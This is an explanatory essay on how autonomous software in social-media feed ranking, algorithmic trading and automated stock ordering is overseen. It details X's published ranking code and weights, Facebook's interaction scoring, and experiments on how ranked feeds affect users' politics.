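# Social-media feeds, automated trading and automated ordering: how software that acts without approval is overseen and held to account

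## What it means for software to decide without approval

An autonomous system is software that carries out decisions without a person approving each one. The most common examples are in social media, trading and retail. Social networks use programs to choose which posts each user sees and in what order, which engineers call feed ranking. Trading firms use programs to buy and sell shares, and retailers use them to order stock from suppliers. People write these programs, set their goals and can switch them off, but they no longer review each decision before it takes effect. This makes oversight and accountability harder. Oversight is the ability to notice, limit, correct or stop what a system does. Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to explain the system's conduct and bear the consequences.

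### Three ordinary decisions

A woman opens a social-media app and sees a photograph from her cousin at the top of the screen. Just before it appeared, software gathered the posts it could show her and a record of what she had liked, replied to and lingered over. A model predicted how likely she was to do each of those things with each post, and the software combined the predictions into a score for each post. The score reflects the system's objective, which is the quantity its builders want it to maximise. Here the objective is engagement, meaning recorded actions such as likes, replies and viewing time. The software put the cousin's photograph first because it scored highest. X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts in broadly this way. Whatever the woman does next, including scrolling past, becomes data for the next prediction.

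At a trading firm, a program reads an exchange's order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. One of its rules is to buy when a share falls a certain distance below its average price over the past minute, on the theory that such dips tend to reverse. The share dips and the program sends an order for 200 shares. The program's objective is to make a profit within the firm's limits on how much stock it will hold. It gets feedback almost at once from whether the order fills, how the price moves, and the updated order book, which already reflects the effect of its own order.

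A supermarket's ordering software goes through the same steps more slowly. Suppose a shop sells ten cartons of oat milk a day and a delivery takes three days. The software forecasts that thirty cartons will sell before a new order can arrive, and the retailer wants ten more in reserve, so the software is set to send the supplier a purchase order when stock falls to forty. The objective is to minimize the combined cost of storing milk, throwing it away and running out of it. Feedback comes from sales, deliveries and unsold stock, and takes days.

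Feeds, trading systems and ordering systems all follow the same loop. They take in data, use a prediction or a rule to pursue an objective, act, and collect feedback that becomes new data. The feedback is incomplete. A feed collects no reactions to the posts it left out, and an ordering system records no sales of oat milk while the shelf is empty, however many people wanted it. The objective can also differ from what the owner wants the system for, a distinction the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) makes. A platform may intend its feed to keep people informed and content, while the software maximises recorded clicks because it can count them.

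### Where the person stands

A person can enter this loop at several points. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can be automated to a different degree. A retailer might automate the stock count and the calculation but leave a buyer to send the order.

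That buyer is a human in the loop, because no order goes out until she approves it. If the software sends orders by itself while she watches and can cancel them, she is a human on the loop. Under full autonomy, or human out of the loop, the software acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. Changing one setting can be enough to move from the first arrangement to the second. According to the European Commission, recommendations become decisions once a system applies them automatically.

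The same phrases appear in the debate on weapons, and so does a warning that human oversight can exist in name only. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on autonomous weapons, separates robots that fire only on human command, robots that fire under an operator who can override them, and robots that need no human input. It counts some of the second group as fully autonomous because their supervision is so limited. It also cites a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but thought an operator who rubber-stamps each engagement provides no effective oversight. The warning also applies to automated ordering, where a buyer who clicks "accept all" on 3,000 order lines without checking them is only nominally in the loop.

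Whether software acts without approval also depends on which decision is meant. High-frequency trading is automated trading that depends on very fast reactions. The definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* used by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the system to work without human intervention for individual trades or orders. People at the firm still pick the strategy, set its limits and watch the day's profit and loss, so they are out of the loop for each order but on the loop for the program as a whole. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022), which traces the history of these terms, also examines a fourth, human in command, which usually refers to the person who decides whether to use the system at all.

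### Autonomy is not intelligence

A system's autonomy depends on who approves its decisions, not on how intelligently it reaches them. The oat-milk rule acts without approval, although it isn't intelligent. A model that finds tumours in scans may be very capable and still have no autonomy, if nothing happens until a doctor signs off.

Some systems follow fixed rules that a person wrote, such as "reorder at forty". Others use a learned model. Engineers choose the type of model and the objective, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit past examples. In *Driverless Finance*, a law article about risks to financial stability, Allen (2020) noted that many financial firms still relied on the simpler kind of algorithm, though she expected learned models to spread. Drawing on the legal scholar Andrew Tutt, she also wrote that it is hard to predict what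 learned models will do in unusual circumstances and hard to explain afterwards why they did it.

Trading law mostly doesn't draw this distinction. The FCA's *algorithmic trading* defines trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines such things as whether to place an order, when, and at what price, with "limited or no human intervention". Under *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, the legal database Better Regulation's copy of the British provision, a system meets that last condition if it makes decisions according to pre-determined parameters at any stage from initiating an order to executing it, so rules written by a programmer are enough.

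Whether such software is also AI depends on the definition. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, mention a review that counted 55 definitions. They define intelligence as selecting the actions that one expects to achieve one's objectives, a standard so broad that the oat-milk rule arguably meets it. The European Union's AI Act is narrower. It requires that a system infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also exclude very simple predictors, and one of their examples, a shop forecasting a product's daily sales from the average, is almost exactly the oat-milk system. A feed that ranks posts with a trained model meets the Act's definition, as do some trading programs but not others.

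The boundary is not clear-cut. Expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have written down, count as AI under the guidelines even though they learn nothing from data. The Commission also ties autonomy closely to inference in one paragraph, but says a few paragraphs later that autonomy does not depend on the technique. A retailer that replaces its average with a machine-learning forecast probably brings its system within the definition, even though the system still sends purchase orders in the same way.

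Whether software is labelled "AI" therefore matters fairly little for oversight. A person can read a fixed rule in advance, which is an advantage, but reading it does not show how it will behave when the data are wrong or when thousands of other programs react to it. In 2012, conventional code that used no machine learning nearly ruined Knight Capital, an American broker, in under an hour.

### How approval fell away

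Early social networks showed the newest posts first. Nobody approved each placement then either, but any reader could state the rule and check it. Ranking replaced this order as people followed more accounts than they could read. Mills and Sætra cite a 2015 report that Facebook picked about 300 posts a day for the average user from some 1,500 candidates, and they point out that no human could make that selection intelligently in the time the app takes to load. In retail, buyers used to count the stock on the shelves and fill in order sheets by hand. Tills that scanned barcodes then gave retailers a running estimate of stock, which software used to suggest orders. Many retailers later let the software send routine orders without approval and had their buyers handle only the exceptions.

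Brokers once agreed trades face to face on exchange floors, and regulators changed how they tracked trades as trading became electronic. The *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, describes this history. For decades, brokers answered the SEC's questions on paper forms nicknamed blue sheets. In the late 1980s, as trading volume rose steeply, the SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with an electronic format. In 2012 the SEC ordered a single audit trail across all markets because the older records were inadequate for such fast, electronic and dispersed trading. The vast majority of securities transactions are now electronic, although some dealing by voice survives on exchange floors.

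The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) reports that the audit trail took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total averages about 611 billion events a day over 252 trading days, compared with the roughly 58 billion daily records expected in the 2016 plan. These counts overstate how often programs made decisions, because a single order can generate several events as it is routed, changed and filled. Trading in exchange-listed American shares averaged $828 billion a day in 2025, according to FINRA (2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

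Feeds and purchase orders have no central record of this kind. Each platform and retailer keeps its own logs, but the number of decisions can be estimated. At Facebook's old rate of 1,500 candidate posts per person per day, software would weigh 1.5 billion posts a day for a million users. Software that checks every product in a chain of 500 shops, with 20,000 products in each, makes ten million ordering decisions a night, most of them to order nothing.

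| | Feed ranking | Automated trading | Automated ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Less than an app takes to load | Far below human reaction time at the fast end | Quick to compute, but often on a daily or weekly cycle |
| Number of decisions | Hundreds of placements per user per day | Unknown, but behind hundreds of billions of recorded events per US trading day | One per product, per shop, per cycle |
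| Cost of one error | Usually trivial; mounts through repetition | From pennies to a large loss, and software can repeat it very fast | From a few spoiled cartons to a warehouse of unsold goods |
| Reversibility | The platform can change the next screen but not what the user has already seen | Poor: the firm usually has to trade back at the going price | Good until the supplier ships; then returns, discounts or waste |
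| Who is harmed | Users, people whom the posts attack, the wider public | The firm, its clients, other investors | The retailer, its suppliers, shoppers who find an empty shelf |

Approving each decision is impractical in two of these columns. A feed would not load if it had to wait for a human editor, and a high-frequency trader could not stay in business if it had to confirm each order. In automated ordering, a buyer could review tomorrow's orders for at least the expensive products, so a retailer that skips this has made a choice about cost. The bottom row matters because trading firms and retailers lose money from many of their own errors, which gives them a reason to look for them, whereas a platform can harm its users without any loss appearing in its accounts.

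### What automation leaves for people to do

People still have work to do when software acts without approval, but the work changes. The classic account of this work is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits, and observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so operators must do the rest, as well as watch the machine and take control when it fails.

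Taking control requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of watching screens, the expert may perform like a novice again. Yet he has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. His knowledge of the process also fades, and he lacks a picture of the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants would build up that picture by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

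Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm can detect problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her most serious objection is that no person can check in real time that the computer is deciding correctly, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. A human monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

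The paper's argument draws on other people's studies, some run in simulators, and fits some of the three systems here better than others. It fits ordering best, because a buyer who has not worked out an order herself for two years may have to do so in the week a main supplier goes bankrupt. In trading, the point about speed matters most. Feed ranking at this scale never had manual operators whose skills could fade, so the point about the impossibility of checking applies there instead.

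Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides the fault until it is out of control. Where people must follow the details of a computer's decisions, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. These remedies all require money or slow the process, and the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice. For failures that unfold within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response rather than a human one. If engineers cannot provide it and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

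## How a feed chooses and orders posts

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so its default feed, "For You", is the easiest to follow from start to finish. The company released parts of an older system in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. It published a replacement on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and major updates followed on 15 May and 13 August. Researchers have criticised these releases as incomplete, but the code shows the order of the steps and, since August, many of the numbers.

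### Gathering the candidates

Suppose the woman with the cousin's photograph opens X. Her phone sends a request to Home Mixer, the program that coordinates everything that follows. According to X's documentation for the May release (X, 2026), Home Mixer first fetches her recent history on the site and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidates, the posts that could appear in her feed, from two main sources.

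One source, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts she follows. The other, Phoenix, finds posts from accounts she doesn't follow. Phoenix can't run a detailed prediction on every post on the network while she waits, so it starts with a rough similarity search. One neural network turns her history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second turns each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results, a calculation called a dot product. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

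In a simplified example, each list has two numbers. If the woman's list is (0.8, 0.1), a post with the list (0.9, 0.2) gets 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while a post with (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so the search returns the first post and probably not the second. Real lists are much longer (256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X supplies with the code). People can rarely say what an individual number means.

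Together the sources return a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code. Home Mixer looks up each post's text, author and media, then applies fixed rules to remove some posts, including duplicates, her own posts, posts she has already seen, subscriber-only posts she can't open, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. The rules also remove posts that exceed an age limit. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report on the August release, puts the limit at 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives different limits for different sources of posts.

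Blocking and muting let users overrule the software completely. If a user has muted an author, the software excludes that author's posts before scoring them, however high they would have scored.

### Predicting what one viewer will do

Phoenix then makes a more careful prediction for each remaining post. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. A chatbot's transformer predicts the next word from the words before it, while Phoenix uses the viewer's past actions to predict what she will do if she sees a particular post.

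The May documentation lists fifteen actions. Eleven count in a post's favour, including liking it, replying, reposting, watching its video, following its author and dwelling on it (pausing to look). The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model predicts the probability that the user will take each action. By August it was making about sixty separate predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and some of them were quantities, such as how many seconds the user would spend looking at the post.

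X's engineers prevented the model from comparing candidates with each other. In a normal transformer, each item in the input can influence how the network processes every other item. Phoenix masks the connections between candidates, so each one draws on the viewer's history but not on the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whichever other posts are in the batch, and X can store and reuse that score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, which is why a quick refresh can bring back much the same feed. But the model can't detect when ten candidates make the same joke, so later steps have to deal with repetition.

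### Adding the predictions up

At this point each post has a set of probabilities, and the feed needs a single order. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The weights work like points, so a like might be worth half a point and a reply five. The score is the total number of points the software predicts this viewer will give the post after seeing it. X gives positive weights to actions it wants to encourage and negative weights to actions that suggest annoyance.

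The May documentation gives the formula without the values, but Twitter published values for its older system in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to that release, lists 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for a report. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, quotes a different reading, in which a reply is worth 27 reposts, about twice the 13.5 figure. Twitter edited the file soon after publishing it, which may explain the difference.

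The table scores two invented posts, first with the 2023 weights, which are no longer used, and then with the weights that Antipov lists for August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The software predicts a 10 percent chance that the viewer will like Post A, a 1 percent chance that she will reply and a 0.01 percent chance that she will report it. For Post B, the chances are 4 percent, 4 percent and 0.05 percent.

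| | Post A, 2023 weights | Post B, 2023 weights | Post A, August 2026 weights | Post B, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.0500 | 0.0200 | 0.0500 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 0.1350 | 0.5400 | 0.0500 | 0.2000 |
| Report | −0.0369 | −0.1845 | −0.0234 | −0.1170 |
| Score | 0.1481 | 0.3755 | 0.0766 | 0.1030 |

Post B scores higher than Post A with both sets of weights because of the replies it is expected to get, even though the software expects it to get fewer than half as many likes and five times as many reports. The formula doesn't account for whether the replies would be friendly, so a post that starts an argument gets the same credit for them as one that starts a conversation. Post B scored two and a half times as much as Post A with the 2023 weights, but only about a third more with the newer August weights.

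The example leaves out dozens of other terms, some of them large. In Antipov's list, the largest positive weight for a common action is 20, for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere. Quoting a post or sending it in a private message has a weight of 5, following the author 4, and reposting 1. The negative weights include −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author and −58.8 for muting them. Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider reporter's reading of the same code, also gives about 20 for a copied link and 5 for a reply.

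The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. After the August release, people misread them, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X's engineers added a note the next day to correct this. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the ranking at all. If a viewer is a thousand times more likely to like a post than to report it, the report term cancels a little under half of what the like term adds.

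Real reports still affect ranking indirectly. They become training data, and the model then predicts more reports from viewers who behave like the people who reported the post. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed. This makes it harder for a group to bury a post by sharing its link and reporting it together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still work through X's moderation systems, which are separate from the formula.

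### Changing the order after scoring

X adjusts the weighted sum to get a post's final score. The model scores each post separately, so one busy account could fill the screen. To prevent this, X reduces the score of each further post by the same author. In the August code, the first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 percent, the third about 44 percent and the fourth about 34 percent, with a floor of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that replies and reposts from followed accounts are also reduced to 75 percent, so only original posts from followed accounts avoid this reduction.

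Adjustments of this size can change the order. Under the August weights, Post B scored 0.103 and Post A scored 0.077. If Post B were its author's second post in the feed, its score would fall to 0.064 and Post A would appear first. If Post B came from a stranger and Post A from someone the viewer follows, their scores would be almost equal.

X's software can also raise one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place from among those with fewer than 1,000 views whose authors have fewer than 1,000 followers. This gives new authors a chance to get their first reactions. Another step selects posts that differ from each other in content, which reduces predicted engagement by some amount.

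The software then selects the 50 highest-ranked posts and checks them against X's visibility rules, which can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. Only about 35 reach the feed, so the extra posts can replace any that are dropped. The rules are stricter for recommendations from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Following an author removes 26 of the checks, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. For example, one of X's spam detectors catches as much spam as possible but raises more false alarms. X accepts those false alarms when it recommends a stranger's post, but not when they would hide a post by someone the viewer follows.

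In the last step, a program inserts adverts and can move ordinary posts so that each advert sits next to material the advertiser would tolerate. The feed a user sees may therefore differ from the order the ranking produced.

### Where people still decide

People at X made the choices behind all of these placements. They decided which actions to count. A post that changed the woman's mind as she scrolled past adds only a second or two of viewing time to the score. They also decided to train the model on reactions. X could have asked users which posts they were glad to have seen, but that would have been slower and produced far less data.

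People at X then set the weights, which show X's priorities more directly than anything in the neural network does. Phoenix might predict, for example, that a post has a 4 percent chance of a reply, but a person has to decide that a reply is worth ten likes. The weights are stored outside the model, so X can change what its feed promotes by editing a configuration file, without retraining anything. Each weight reflects how much X values an action and also corrects for how rare the action is, so a reader of the file can't tell how much of the −234 is disapproval and how much is a correction for rarity.

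In the summer of 2026, for example, X changed how its feed weighs predicted replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that the company had already dealt with the problem. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he said that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), because angry replies led people to see more of it. He said X had therefore given that prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends.

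The August code does contain such a change, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a smaller one. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for their original posts, which multiplies the weight by four rather than fifteen. Bier may have described the addition of 15 as a multiplication. If Post A's author and the reader followed each other, the post's reply term would rise from 0.05 to 0.20 and its total to about 0.227, more than twice Post B's. Bier also claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer had not noticed this in their own feed, but a product manager's post and a journalist's impression are not enough to establish whether it happened.

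X's staff assumed that people argue less with their friends, so they added a number to the code that gave friends' posts an advantage. The change did not make the formula any better at distinguishing angry replies from kind ones.

People write the filters as well. The August code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations, and a comment above it quotes the relevant statute. The code also includes a label, reserved for emergencies, that puts a post behind a warning and removes it from the home feed. Somebody at X has to decide what counts as an emergency. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that its engineers would consider code changes submitted by the public, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X decides whether to adopt those changes.

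Finally, people choose the test that a change has to pass. Platforms usually try a new setting on a random share of users and compare the results with everyone else's. X's code, for example, can assign each pairing of a post and a viewer to one of a hundred fixed groups and withhold the post from some groups, although the published setting for that test is zero. A company that judges every trial by engagement will keep the changes that increase engagement, whatever its staff hoped to achieve. The test can therefore override the choice of weights, as Facebook found after 2018.

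### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". People would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands, and he expected them to spend less time on the site as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal*, drew on internal documents to report a further motive. Facebook's staff had seen comments and other activity decline during 2017 and worried that people would stop using the site.

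Engineers put the slogan into practice by assigning points to each kind of interaction. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty. Multipliers then raised or lowered the total depending on how closely the two people were connected. The method is the same as X's, with a prediction for each kind of interaction and a weight chosen by staff. It also shares the weakness that a long, furious comment earns as many points as a long, affectionate one.

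Facebook's own researchers noticed the consequences of the new ranking and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had adapted to the ranking. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have other reasons to attack each other. A Facebook spokeswoman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions.

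One of the remedies staff proposed was to drop the part of the formula that rewarded posts for the later reshares they were likely to set off. Facebook did this for civic and health topics in 2020. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal note about extending the change to other subjects, in which an employee reported that Zuckerberg would not go ahead if it materially lowered the meaningful-interactions measure. Facebook had introduced that measure to improve people's experience, but by 2020 was using it to decide whether to adopt proposed improvements.

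*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post*, describes how Facebook changed the weight of the angry reaction. From 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like, on the theory that a stronger response signals greater interest. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and cut it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their overall activity did not fall, so this change did not involve the trade-off between reducing harmful content and keeping users active that Facebook's staff had argued about for years.

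### How far learned models have replaced written rules

Other platforms describe their systems in prose but don't publish the weights, so a reader can't repeat the calculation for Posts A and B. TikTok explained in *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2020) that finishing a long video counts for more than a weak signal such as living in the same country as its creator. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the system combines clicks and viewing time with surveys in which people rate videos from one to five stars, and that a model predicts ratings for people who were not surveyed. Unlike X's formula, YouTube's objective therefore includes people's stated opinions. In 2023, Meta began publishing "system cards" that describe the kinds of data and predictions used in each part of Facebook and Instagram.

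All of these companies use learned models to make the predictions. Since 2023, X has changed the inputs to its models. Twitter's main ranking model used about 6,000 features, according to *Reference & Glossary*, a companion to the guide to the 2023 code. A feature is an input that engineers define, such as how often a user has liked a certain author's posts. Before the main model ran, a simpler one with about 20 features narrowed the pool of posts. helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, compares that system to a city that different teams had built in layers over a decade.

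X says that it has since removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" (rules of thumb written by people). Phoenix instead learns which patterns in a user's history matter. The claim is reasonably accurate for how the system judges relevance, but not for the feed as a whole. The August code contains many numbers that people chose, including the 0.75 for strangers' posts and the 25 percent floor for prolific authors. It also contains SimClusters, a component of the 2023 system that finds posts from accounts a user doesn't follow.

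Readers can learn less from the code now that learned models have a larger role. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, argues that preferences once visible in the source code now lie inside the trained model, which has learned to favour whatever attracts attention. It also says this gives X a right-wing slant, a claim about outcomes that the code alone can't confirm. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* made a related point in 2023, that a model's behaviour depends much more on its training data than on its design. X's code shows that a stranger's post loses a quarter of its score, but not why Phoenix gave that post a 4 percent chance of a reply, because Phoenix learned to make that prediction from the recorded behaviour of X's users.

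## What feed ranking does to the people who use it

Researchers study how feeds affect people by assigning them to different feeds at random, so that later differences between the groups are likely to come from the feeds. If people chose their own feeds, the groups might differ because angry people choose angrier feeds. X trains its ranking model on what people do, but the model's predictions don't show how the feed affects them. Most of the large experiments have been about American politics, and many measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters.

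A post's position alone affects how much attention it gets. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's "popular" page, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would pick it to read by about 40 percent, although participants rarely gave position as a reason. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. A feed can therefore influence what people read without changing what they think of any single post. It is harder to find out whether weeks or months of using a ranked feed change people's opinions.

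### Turning ranking off

The best-known test ran on Facebook and Instagram from late September to late December 2020, around the US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. They moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the rest on the ranked one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

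People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, views about political issues or political knowledge.

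A result like this rules out only effects above a certain size. The Meta experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Three months without ranking therefore probably had little effect on the average participant's hostility. However, the experiment could not measure effects that reach everybody at once. For example, if ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, those posts appear in chronological feeds too.

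The experiment's comparison group is also disputed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to make voter-fraud misinformation less visible. The original paper did not report these "break-glass" measures, so the ranked feed in the experiment may have shown less misinformation than Facebook's usual one.

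Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in this period. The original paper reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent fall and had that effect throughout the experiment, the difference between the feeds would normally be only about 22 percent. This calculation is rough because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover exactly the same dates as the experiment.

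The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, which partly answers the criticism. The criticism also mostly concerns what people saw. It weakens the idea that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, but it does not show that ranking changed anyone's attitudes. The experiment can't establish what would have happened under Facebook's ordinary ranking, and outsiders can't work it out because Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the changes.

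### Turning ranking on

The Meta participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiment began, so any effect on their politics might already have happened. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. When they recruited American users in summer 2023, 76 percent used the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological feed. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

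The experiment therefore turned ranking on for some people and off for others. The table compares each group with similar users whose feed setting did not change. Effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
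| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative views would move a person from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. About 20 percent of people who stayed on the chronological feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25 percent of those who switched to the ranked one. But those who switched were no more likely to call themselves Republicans and felt no more hostile to the other party. Turning ranking off had no significant effect on any of the political outcomes.

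Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people follow new accounts. A browser extension recorded the posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 15 percent of the chronological feed and 17 percent of the ranked one. Posts by political activists rose from 22 percent to 27 percent, while news organisations' posts fell from 27 percent to 11 percent. People who switched to the ranked feed then became more likely to follow conservative activists.

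Suppose a man sees an activist's post in the ranked feed and follows the activist. If he later switches to the chronological feed, he'll still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts he follows. The researchers found this pattern after the experiment, when the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. This may also be why the Meta experiment found no effect, since its participants kept their friends and followed accounts when they lost the ranking.

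The result for turning ranking on comes from only 1,206 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed over the default before the study began. They may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond to ranking. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics and still found that turning ranking on and turning it off had different effects, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. The change also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

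The experiment supports the Leibniz-HBI institute's claim that X's ranking favours the right, but only for the 2023 system. Elon Musk's ownership may not fully explain this. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

### What people say they want to see

There would be less reason to worry about which posts ranked feeds promote if the feeds showed people what they wanted. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten posts that each person's ranked feed would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each post, including whether they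 wanted to see more like it.

Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents after seeing the posts. Users rated the ranked posts only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated the ranked political posts lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political posts, at least, time spent is a poor guide to what people say they want.

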